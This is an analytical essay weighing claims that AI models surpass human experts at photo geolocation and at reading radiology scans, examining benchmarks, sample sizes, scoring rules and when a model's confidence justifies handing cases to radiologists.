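1. To draw the cells, the team started with small administrative districts and merged neighbours until each cell held enough training photographs. No cell crosses a national border, because road markings and signs often change there. An algorithm then split crowded districts, such as those in big cities, around clusters of photographs. This produced 2,203 cells.
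2. During training, the network got partial credit for cells near the right one. For each cell, the credit is exp(−(a − b)/75), where a is the distance in kilometres from the photograph to that cell's centre and b is the distance to the right cell's centre. Suppose a photograph comes from a spot 20 km from its own cell's centre. A neighbouring cell whose centre is 95 km away earns 0.37, and one 320 km away earns 0.02. Without this step, placing a Ghanaian street in the next district would count as just as wrong as placing it in Peru.
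3. To make a guess, PIGEON takes its five most probable cells and looks in each for the cluster of training photographs most similar to the new picture. It weighs that similarity against the cell's probability, picks a cluster and answers with the coordinates of the most similar location in it.

PIGEON can therefore only output one of its 100,000 training locations, so it cannot get within a kilometre of a target unless one of them is that close.

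On 5,000 Street View locations it had not trained on, PIGEON named the right country 92.0% of the time and had a median error of 44 km. It used four pictures per location, one in each direction. In an earlier version, using four pictures instead of one raised country accuracy from 75% to 88% and cut the median error from 131 km to 61 km. A comparison is therefore badly unbalanced if one side sees a single frame and the other can look around.

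### PIGEON's matches

PIGEON played 458 online GeoGuessr duels through a browser extension against players who did not know they faced a program. Its typical error was smaller than that of players at every level, including the Champion Division. About 1.8% of the locations lay within 100 metres of one in its training data, too few to explain the result, and experienced players have also seen many locations before.

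The humans could move along the street to look for a sign, while PIGEON had only its four screenshots. But a program that guesses quickly can rush its opponents, because once one side in a duel has guessed, the other may have as little as 15 seconds left. The duels therefore measured a combination of accuracy and speed.

PIGEON also played six games against Trevor Rainbolt, a professional player with a large online following, and won all six. If the two were equally good, PIGEON would win all six only 1.6% of the time, so it was very probably the better player under those rules.

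Haas and colleagues call PIGEON the first model to "reliably beat the most experienced players" of GeoGuessr. The duels support the claim that it was more accurate than the average Champion Division player in hurried online play, but they don't show that it was better than the best of the division's roughly 6,500 players. Beating one professional doesn't show this either, unless that professional was the best in the world at the time.

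### OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025

PIGEON was a specialist model. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a general-purpose model, and users soon found that it was also good at photo geolocation. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of a nearly empty beach, and o3 correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation cited the colour of the sand, the surf, the grey winter sky and the style of a kite.

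Sam Patterson, a player ranked Master I, just below the Champion Division, then played five rounds against o3. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 named all five countries correctly, twice landed within a few hundred metres, and won by 23,179 points to 22,054. But Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, points out that o3 was closer in only two of the five rounds. Its 1,125-point lead is about what a player loses by misplacing one photograph by 380 km.

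Patterson also reminded o3 to read the false GPS coordinates he had planted in the image files. For a scene in the coffee-growing Andes, the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok. o3 identified them as wrong and did not use them. This shows that it could locate the scene without a correct tag, when the main suspicion at the time was that it relied on such tags. But coordinates in Bangkok were easy to recognize as false. Patterson also acknowledged that o3 had searched the web in two of the five rounds, though he thought the search had mattered in only one.

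Hasnain (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, quotes Patterson's conclusion, after about 20 rounds of testing, that o3 played at the level of "Master I or better". Patterson was faster, making most guesses in under two minutes, while o3 often needed more than four. On this evidence o3 was about as good as a strong amateur, which is a weaker claim than the one made for PIGEON.

### Scott Alexander's private photographs

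Some people suspected that o3 had found Piper's beach through metadata or earlier conversations. Scott Alexander tested this in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He took one scene from Street View and the rest from old personal photographs that had never been online. He copied screenshots into a drawing program to remove the metadata, and flipped the pictures left to right to make them harder to match with Street View.

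He also used Piper's long prompt, which instructs the model to list what is visible in the photo before interpreting anything, to name five candidate regions, and to look for evidence against its top candidate.

| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain (Street View) | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | North of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
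| Student's dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | Ohio State University, as an example of a large campus |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong as fourth choice |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander then told o3 that the river photograph dated from 2008. o3 made the Mekong its first choice, but picked a stretch more than a thousand miles from where the photograph was taken. The miss on the house is the most surprising, because that photograph had far more clues than the one of the plain. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had named and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. The model had put the chance that its guess was within 15 km at 40%, and the chance of Michigan or neighbouring Ontario at only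 about 10%.

Alexander was impressed and wondered whether o3 had exceeded the range of human ability. Patterson's narrow defeat suggested that it hadn't, and a few other people who tried the same five images had beaten o3's score. Alexander replied that Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, which Piper said made o3 markedly better. He also argued that the images were too easy, since about half had legible place names and he could often get within 10 to 50 miles with no training. On such a set, the winner may just be whoever happens to click closest to the exact spot. Alexander doubted that any human could have located the beach or the rocks.

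The second reply is right that Patterson's match was too easy to show that o3 is better than the best humans, but that isn't evidence that o3 is better. Testing that would have required giving top players the pictures of the beach and the rocks, and nobody did. The cases were also selected for being remarkable. People heard about Piper's beach because the guess was astonishing, and one exact hit in six pictures is a less astonishing record. Kala Pattar, where Alexander planted the flag, is a popular viewpoint among trekkers near Everest, so a well-travelled player might have recognised the terrain too.

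Alexander ended up somewhat reassured. o3 cited clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky, and it failed on pictures that seemed to contain almost nothing. This is evidence against the idea that o3 was doing something no human can do at all.

### GeoRC: three experts and nine models

Later in 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat ran two larger trials. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's August report, says that OpenAI's o4-mini-high won the June trial of 500 tests. Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, did better than most of the models. When Bellingcat repeated the trial in August with newer models, Google's AI Mode came first and GPT-5 did worse than some of its predecessors. Both trials compared the models only with each other and with Google Lens, so they can't show whether any model had surpassed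 human experts.

In November 2025 a claim spread that Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had outscored professional GeoGuessr players. GeoRC, from January 2026, is better evidence because it reports results for named experts. They were Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion, and two players in the Champion Division. Talreja and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on Street View scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps. The study is mainly about how well people and models explain their guesses, but it also reports how often each named the right country.

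| | Right country | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Radu Casapu | 97.3% | 146 of 150 |
| Joshua Diao | 96.7% | 145 of 150 |
| Tejas Santanam | 90.0% | 135 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 456 of 500 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 452 of 500 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 442 of 500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 389 of 500 |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages. All three experts worked on the same 150 scenes and divided another 350 among themselves. The human percentages match whole numbers of scenes out of 150, and the model percentages match whole numbers out of 500.

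If the 150 scenes were as hard as the full 500, Casapu led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. Casapu had already won the world championship, so his top score on this test is not the only reason to call him the "best expert". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.2 points more than Santanam, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so neither was clearly better.

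The comparison with the average expert is also undecided. The three experts averaged 94.7%, 3.5 percentage points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard error of this difference is about 2.7 points, which accounts for the small sample of Champion Division players and the wide variation in their scores.

A majority vote of the three experts would have been right on at least 141 of the 150 scenes, or 94%. The vote would fail only on scenes that at least two of them got wrong. Casapu or Diao must have been wrong on any such scene, and they made nine mistakes between them. If the experts' mistakes were unrelated, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time.

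All of this assumes the shared scenes were typical. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% of the 150 shared scenes right and about 90% of the other 350, its overall score would still be 91.2%, but Casapu's lead on the shared scenes would be only a little over two points. Scoring the models on the shared scenes alone would remove the need for this assumption.

The experts had help from both the compass and the map. They sometimes matched the line of a road to the map, which the models could not do. All the models got the same prompt, and Talreja and colleagues say that tailoring the prompt to each model might have raised their scores.

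### How both claims can be true

Talreja and colleagues write that PIGEON's creators claim it outperforms the best players, but that experiments by Talreja's team suggest "humans still reign supreme". They add that the difference is small and probably depends on how the test works.

The duels compared typical distance errors, while GeoRC counted correct countries. A model that usually guesses very close to the right spot but names the wrong country one time in twelve can have a smaller median error than a champion and still get fewer countries right. PIGEON's country accuracy was 92.0% on different Street View scenes, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's and well below Casapu's. The experts in GeoRC also wrote out their evidence for every scene, which takes much longer than a duel allows.

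PIGEON's results are therefore evidence that a model was more accurate than the average expert under time pressure. GeoRC is evidence that the general-purpose models of 2025 were less accurate than the best expert at identifying the country a scene was in. Mao and colleagues found a similar result using recorded championship finals, in which the better finalist outscored the best model.

Neither study says much about the models of late 2026. The newest model in GeoRC came out in November 2025.

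### Flat scores near the top of the scale

Public leaderboards are one place to look for newer results, and the best known is GeoBench. Its creator, ccmdi, describes it as a test of whether language models can do spatial reasoning that they were not mainly trained for. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, it uses five community maps from GeoGuessr, including an urban map, a rural one and one made up of users' own photographs. Most models were tested on about 100 images per map, but some expensive ones were tested on as few as 20. One guess on the wrong continent lowers the average by about 40 points over 100 images and by 200 over 20. The expensive models are often the strongest, so the scores that matter most for a comparison with experts can be the least precise.

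A smaller leaderboard from early 2026, *GeoGuessBench*, ranks 15 models on 73 street-level locations. Gemini 3 Pro leads with an average of 4,771 points out of 5,000, while OpenAI's o3, which is seven months older, averages 4,671. They identify the correct country 95% and 93% of the time, a difference of one or two photographs. From these scores alone, models might appear to have nearly stopped improving.

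The small gain is more likely due to the test than to the models. o3 already had more than 93% of the available points, so even a perfect successor could have gained only 329. Gemini 3 Pro gained 100. But two guesses on the wrong continent are enough to produce a 100-point gap over 73 locations, so the test can't show whether the models really improved.

Tests with more room do separate the models. For Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers gave several models 6,000 photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr, with no tools and no metadata:

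| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The best model, Mythos 5, has a median error about a fifth of that of Opus 5, which is also made by Anthropic. The company attributes the difference to better vision and more knowledge of the world. Given a photo of a pub called the Stag's Head, Mythos 5 correctly chose Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand and chose Melbourne and Wellington, respectively. The models differ in size as well as age, so the table doesn't measure progress over time, but it does show that there was still plenty of room for improvement on the task.

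### "Approaching superhuman" in September 2026

Anthropic concluded from these results that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It ran the test to find out how useful its models would be to someone trying to locate people for military or intelligence purposes.

No human looked at the 6,000 photographs. Anthropic instead used the errors that Haas and colleagues had recorded for human players in PIGEON's 458 duels. The median error was 151 km for Champion Division players, 174 km for Master Division players and 1,714 km for Gold Division players. Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are a proxy and that the duels used Street View images.

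Some of the differences put the models at a disadvantage. They saw one frame, while the players could turn around and move. Flickr photographs are also more varied than Street View, and players who have spent years on Street View would lose the cues from its cars and cameras. But the players were in timed duels whose rounds get harder as the match goes on, which is why PIGEON's error was higher in the duels than on its test set. With more time and ordinary rounds, champions would probably have had a median error below 151 km.

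The choice of photographs matters most. PIGEOTTO, a sister model of PIGEON that Haas and colleagues built for ordinary photographs, had a median error of 71 km on one standard test set and 415 km on another. That is an almost sixfold difference for the same model, so a fourfold gap between a model tested on one set of photographs and humans tested on another could come from the photographs alone.

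Flickr users also take many pictures in the same popular places. In four older test sets of Flickr photographs, most pictures were taken within 100 metres of one in a standard Flickr training set. Anthropic repeated its test with photographs from after the models' training data ended and got similar results, so the models had probably not just memorised the images. The models may still have learned to recognise the places from other people's photographs, which is a real skill, but famous places would be easier for the human experts too.

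The claim may well be true, since a model that places nearly a quarter of ordinary photographs within a kilometre, from a single frame and without searching, would be hard for anyone to beat. But the proxy can't establish the claim. Giving a few hundred of the same photographs to about 20 Champion Division players, with a reasonable time limit, would provide much better evidence than the duels do, and would cost little compared with training a model.

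### Tests by investigators and fact-checkers

Bellingcat responded to Anthropic's claim with a new trial. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for one pair of coordinates for each. Claude Opus and Fable did best, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The top models placed over half of the photographs within 25 km of their true locations, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km.

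Besides GeoGuessr points, the investigators used a logarithmic score, on which reducing an error from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km. The logarithmic score suits their work because proving where an air strike happened requires identifying the street, not just the province. They found that models had improved markedly since 2025 but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot, and concluded that humans are still needed.

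Postma and Ramalho's conclusion that people must check the results is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the models are approaching superhuman accuracy. A model can be more accurate than every human expert and still be wrong too often for anyone to publish its answers unchecked.

Fact-checkers at The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news outlet, ran a smaller test, described in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). They collected ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, removed the coordinates and gave the pictures to six models and tools. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. The article compares this with the 151 km for Champion Division players, which makes the model look almost 400 times as accurate.

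The ratio means very little. ChatGPT placed six of the ten photographs within a kilometre, so its median error had to be below 1 km, however bad the other four guesses were. Three of its guesses were more than 25 km off, and it finished behind two other tools on total points. It could also search the web, which the players in the duels could not. For a seaside photograph from Chile, it found a government decree that mentioned a pier and promenade like those in the picture. The fact-checkers warn that ten photographs and a single run are too few to rank the models.

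Before the test, the fact-checkers had rated how hard each picture would be for a person to locate, from 1 to 10. They gave the lowest rating to a picture of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, which showed a landmark and a clear bus-stop sign. That picture ranked only seventh out of ten in the six tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a picture from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated 5, and all six placed it within a kilometre of the right spot.

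## Radiology: models against radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He later backed away from the forecast. The Decoder reports that he had considered only the image analysis part of radiologists' work, and that radiologists are still overburdened.

The forecast also oversimplified image analysis. A radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan has to notice anything wrong in any organ, while most medical models detect a single disease. The claim that CheXNet exceeded radiologists concerned only pneumonia, and PANORAMA's system detects one type of pancreatic cancer. Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, told 澎湃新闻 that training such a model usually takes two years per disease. At that rate, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 findings.

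### One model for 146 findings

On 18 September 2026, *Science* published a paper on DAMO RADAR, a model that the DAMO Academy developed with a hospital at Zhejiang University and other institutions. It checks 18 organs and other structures for 146 findings at once. It reads only contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen, so it is a specialist model compared with GPT or Gemini, although its developers call it a generalist.

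According to *RADAR*, the developers' own summary, they trained the model on more than 400,000 examinations, using reports radiologists had already written instead of asking anyone to mark the lesions. The simplest way to do this is to train a model to match whole scans to whole reports, but that worked badly because an abnormality may be tiny and a model can match a scan to its report by other cues. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) describes how the developers found a better method by watching radiologists, who check the abdomen one organ at a time.

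1. Software separates the scan into organs and other structures.
2. It pairs each one with the part of the report that describes it. This gave 15 million pairs, or roughly 37 per examination.
3. The model learns to rate each organ as similar to its own description.
4. To look for a liver tumour, the model compares the liver with two phrases, one for a tumour and one for no tumour. The difference in similarity shows how suspicious the liver looks, and a heat map shows the doctor where to check.

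The results were consistent across several tests:

| Test | What it covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 39,160 examinations, 146 findings | 0.913 (mean) |
| Eight outside centres | 68 to 136 findings per centre | About 0.895 (mean) |
| Emergency scans | 27,267 scans, 17 common acute conditions | 0.904 (mean) |
| Two groups with diagnoses from pathology | Four cancers | 0.891 to 0.984 |

The outside centres covered fewer findings, so the two figures in the small drop from 0.913 to 0.895 aren't directly comparable. The pathology results are the strongest evidence. If the other answer keys came from radiologists' reports, RADAR could score higher by repeating omissions it learned from similar reports.

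A high AUC for each finding also doesn't guarantee a usable list of findings for each patient, a problem that models looking for one disease don't have. Suppose the developers set every cut-off for 95% specificity. A patient with nothing wrong would still get about seven false alarms, because 5% of 146 findings is 7.3. Reducing that to one would require an average specificity of 99.3%, and sensitivity would fall.

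A group of 11 senior and 15 junior radiologists from 14 institutions judged scans from 300 patients. RADAR's average performance was better than that of all the juniors and eight of the seniors, and slightly worse than that of the other three seniors. That puts it at about the 88th percentile of the whole group and the 73rd of the seniors. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, where "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile, it would count as "Competent" in both comparisons.

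It isn't clear what "performance" means here. 新智元 calls the measure average accuracy, which would be a poor choice because a reader who reports nothing can still score highly. If a patient has five of the 146 findings, that reader is right about the other 141 and scores 97%. The radiologists may also have worked faster than they normally would. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, says that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal CT scan, so 300 scans would take 100 to 150 hours. Radiologists would normally also know the patient's symptoms and history.

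A trial registration could have settled the choice of measure in advance. Syfrah's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology* (2025), a copy of a registration that appears to describe the same project, gives the model's overall performance as the primary outcome but lists AUC, F1, sensitivity and specificity as ways to measure it. The team submitted the registration 18 months after the study began. The developers conclude only that generalist AI can "match" human experts.

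A narrower model has gone a little further. For *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model called HoloCT on two tasks where radiologists often miss things, and used tissue diagnoses as the reference standard. They compared it with the most accurate senior radiologist on each task:

| Scans | Radiologist right | HoloCT right | Only HoloCT right | Only radiologist right |
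|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (141) | 110 | 115 | 11 | 6 |
| Colon (166) | 138 | 147 | 15 | 6 |

Choosing the top-scoring radiologist for the comparison biases it against the model. Even so, two equally good readers would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about 33% of the time, and at least as uneven as 15 to 6 about 8% of the time. The results suggest, but do not establish, that HoloCT is better than these radiologists. The thyroid task was also awkward for people, because the scans had no contrast agent and a doctor who suspected a thyroid tumour could use ultrasound.

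### The same prostate model at three sites

The earlier PI-CAI study could not show that its prostate model was non-inferior to the readings made in routine care. A successor, PI-CAI-2B, has come closer. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that Anindo Saha and colleagues trained it on 18,471 MRI scans and tested it on three outside groups. The model had an AUC of 0.86 in PRIME, a group of 476 patients from a diagnostic setting. In the two groups from screening programmes, its AUC was 0.89 in STHLM3-MRI (1,108 patients) and 0.84 in IP1-PROSTAGRAM (390 patients).

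In PRIME, the model agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis in 83% of cases, compared with 67.4% for unassisted radiologists. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. Saha and colleagues still conclude only that the model performs about as well as standard-of-care readings. Their caution makes sense, because agreement depends on the cut-offs used for the model and the radiologists, and on how good the standard-of-care diagnosis was.

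How the model compared with radiologists depended heavily on the screening site. The researchers used a cut-off that gave the model a sensitivity of 73–76% and a specificity of 88–90%. In STHLM3-MRI, the model found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

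Only the IP1-PROSTAGRAM result is clearly an improvement. In STHLM3-MRI, the model may simply have had a lower threshold than the local radiologists for calling a scan suspicious. If the radiologists there found 50 cancers and caused 100 unnecessary biopsies, the model would find about 63 and cause more than 200, which is at least eight extra biopsies for each extra cancer. Doctors and patients have to decide whether that is worthwhile, and they can't tell from the AUC of 0.89. Saha and colleagues recommend that hospitals test such a model on their own patients and keep monitoring it, since the mix of patients can change.

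### Radiology's Last Exam

General-purpose models did much worse than certified radiologists on RadLE, a test of 50 hard cases. Datta and colleagues gave each radiologist and model one image per case, with no patient history, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

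Two radiologists chose the cases and kept only those with a diagnosis that could be derived from the image. This favours humans because it excludes any disease that radiologists can't recognise from a picture, but it doesn't explain a gap of 53 points.

Many of the mistakes were errors of perception. In one case, GPT-5 missed a ureter that had ballooned into the bladder, reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another, it made a reasoning error, describing signs of overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray but then calling the X-ray normal. Setting GPT-5 to its highest reasoning effort increased the time per case from 10 to 66 seconds but raised its score only from 25% to 26%.

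The models improved quickly, though. Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, from November 2025, came from a single run through its web interface. Over three runs through Google's API, it scored between 52% and 60%, averaging 57%. In one example from CRASH Lab, GPT-5 had mistaken an inflamed appendix for a folded bowel, while Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described the swelling and ruled out similar conditions.

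It is less clear that Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees, because their 45% accuracy conflicts with other figures in the RadLE paper. Datta and colleagues also report the trainees' accuracy by type of scan: 57% on 24 CT images, 58% on 13 MRI images and 53% on 13 X-rays. Weighted by the number of images, those figures average 56%, and a breakdown by body system gives about 55%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 30%, which matches its overall score. If the breakdowns are right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. It trailed the certified radiologists by too much for this discrepancy to change that result.

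### Winning at exam questions while failing at images

In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 beat human experts on the image questions in MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice medical questions. Datta and colleagues cite a 24% margin in reasoning. On RadLE, the same model scored barely a third of what radiologists did. Both results can be true because the tests compared GPT-5 with different people on different tasks.

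The humans in the MedXpertQA comparison were "pre-licensed medical experts", people who did not yet have a licence to practise. The best humans in RadLE were board-certified radiologists. A model can be better than the pre-licensed group at medicine in general and still be worse than the radiologists at reading scans.

Exam questions also contain a lot of information besides the image. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* shows a question about a man in his 30s who had temporary trouble with speech. The options are glioblastoma, haemangioblastoma, metastatic brain tumour, oligodendroglioma and lymphoma. Glioblastomas, metastases and brain lymphomas are more common in older people, and haemangioblastomas usually grow in the cerebellum, away from the main language areas. Someone who knows this can pick oligodendroglioma, the right answer, without looking at the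 scan. RadLE gives no history or answer options.

OpenAI's models show the same contrast. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that o1 answered 56 of 95 questions from a radiology conference correctly, or 59%, an accuracy comparable to that of two senior radiologists. Its successor o3 scored 23% on RadLE. (With 95 questions, the 95% interval for o1's score runs from 49% to 68%, so "comparable" leaves room for a sizeable difference.)

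*ABRA* (2026) separates the two abilities more directly. It tested models on the software that radiologists use to view scans and record findings. When the models received the correct annotations, they completed 84–100% of the annotation tasks, which shows that they could use the software. When they had to find and mark the abnormalities themselves, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 25%, and no other model completed more than 3%.

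Other tests point to the same weakness. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays, using CT scans as the basis for the correct answers. The most sensitive model found only 27.3% of the nodules, according to DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*. A CT scan can show nodules that nobody could see on an X-ray, so radiologists would have missed some too.

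Some models report too many findings. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, answered yes to 88% of questions about whether a CT scan showed a given finding, although the right answer was yes only 17% of the time. It was right on 28% of questions, and a second model, Clef, was right on 78%. Both scored below the 83% that a model would get by answering no every time.

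There are signs of improvement in late 2026. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if two scans line up, a routine check that trained people usually do by eye. Leading general-purpose models could now do it effectively. Smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned did as well or better on the tasks they were trained for, but much worse on new ones.

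*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, on medical images from which the abnormality had been digitally removed. If a model still reports the abnormality, that is weak evidence that it ignored the image, because the removal may have been incomplete. When two human readers checked 32 of the erased images, both said the abnormality was still present in 13 of them, far above the limit set in advance. Either the editing left traces or the readers were guessing, since they also reported an abnormality in 36% of their readings of images that had none.

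### RadLE 2.0 and its scoring

The first RadLE prompted models to give a diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty. RadLE 2.0, from 2026, collects a confidence level from 0 to 4 and lets readers answer "I don't know". On its main measure, RadLE-C, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for the radiologists.

On plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly matched the radiologists, after trailing them by 26 to 32 points on the first test. The model is the same, so the change must come mostly from the new cases, readers or rules. The rules could explain some of it, because a radiologist who says "I don't know" gets no credit, while a model that guesses will sometimes be right. If the radiologists declined 40 of the 200 cases and could have guessed ten of them correctly, their accuracy would be five points lower than under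 the old rules.

RadLE-C is supposed to correct for this by penalising confident mistakes. A right answer earns points according to the stated confidence, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is ten points per case. If a reader stakes c points on an answer that has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

When p is above 0.5, the expected score grows with c, so a reader gets the most points by claiming full confidence. A reader who is 55% sure should therefore claim to be certain. When p is below 0.5, the reader should say "I don't know". The Decoder doesn't list the points for each confidence level, but this strategy is best whenever a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains at the same level, and the highest level is worth the most.

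A different rule would reward honesty. Let q be the stated probability of being right. A right answer earns 10(2q − q²) points and a wrong one loses 10q². As in RadLE 2.0, full confidence wins or loses ten points. But the expected score is now 10p² − 10(q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. Here are the expected scores for a reader who has a 60% chance of being right, assuming that RadLE's points rise in equal steps:

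| Stated confidence | Matching gains and losses | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Claiming certainty instead of 50% confidence doubles the reader's expected score under RadLE's rule but lowers it by 1.5 points under the quadratic rule. If the radiologists honestly reported moderate confidence, as doctors should, while the models claimed certainty, RadLE-C understates the radiologists' lead.

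The quadratic rule has a drawback too, because any honest guess, however unlikely, has a positive expected score, so saying "I don't know" never improves the expected score. A test of when to defer to a doctor needs to reflect the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a right answer gains, answering raises the expected score only when p is above k/(k + 1). RadLE 2.0 uses k = 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. If a missed cancer were nine times as bad as a correct diagnosis is good, the threshold would be 90%.

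A single total can also hide very different behaviour. Both of these invented models would score 760, almost exactly what Claude Fable 5 scored, if they gave every answer with full confidence:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers | 138 | 62 | 0 |
| Model that defers | 100 | 24 | 76 |

A hospital with radiologists available would probably prefer the second model, because it makes far fewer mistakes and hands over the cases it can't solve. CRASH Lab publishes a separate handover index, on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first. The lab also found that several models would have scored much better on the test if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine were the worst at declining. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

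### When a model should leave the case to a radiologist

A model's confidence is useful only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 70% of cases and a radiologist on 85%, and the hospital lets the model decide the half of the cases where it is most confident. If the model is right on 95% of that half and the radiologist on 85% of the rest, overall accuracy is 90%, higher than either achieves alone. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, overall accuracy is 77.5%, and the hospital would do better to have the radiologist read every case.

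Good calibration on average is not enough for choosing which cases to hand over. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

Current models are often highly confident in wrong answers. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites earlier tests of vision-language models on brain MRI scans in which the models' mean confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. A rule that accepted any answer with at least 80% confidence would let many of those mistakes through.

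Cases with no usable image are the easiest to decline. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models by replacing mammograms with blank images or unrelated photographs, or leaving them out, and offering "none of the above" as an answer. On questions about how suspicious the breast looked, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75–100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma, a model built for medicine, never chose it for the unusable images. A model that gives a diagnosis from a blank image is unlikely to notice when a real scan is too unclear to read.

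*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that can make medical models state their confidence more accurately. When the researchers accepted only answers above a fixed confidence level, their models declined more of the uncertain cases and gave fewer wrong recommendations than the alternatives, which made a recommendation in almost every case, however difficult. The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few possible answers. A radiology report has no fixed list of answers, and a model may report high confidence in one finding but miss another elsewhere in the scan.

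## Findings that experts cannot see in the image

RadLE contains only cases that radiologists can diagnose from the image, so it can't show whether a model picks up signs that radiologists cannot see. The best evidence comes from pancreatic cancer. Doctors usually find this disease late, and many patients had a CT scan for another reason in the years before diagnosis.

### Overlooked and invisible cancers

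Suppose a radiologist reports that a patient's pancreas looks normal, and a year later the patient has pancreatic cancer. The radiologist may have overlooked a small tumour that a colleague can point to on the old scan. But the scan may also show nothing that anyone would call a tumour, even knowing the later diagnosis. Researchers call such a cancer "visually occult" (*AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, GI & Hepatology News).

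If a model marks a tumour that a radiologist overlooked, the radiologist can look again and may agree within minutes. But when experts cannot see the cancer in the image at all, the evidence has to come from another kind of scan, a tissue sample or a later diagnosis.

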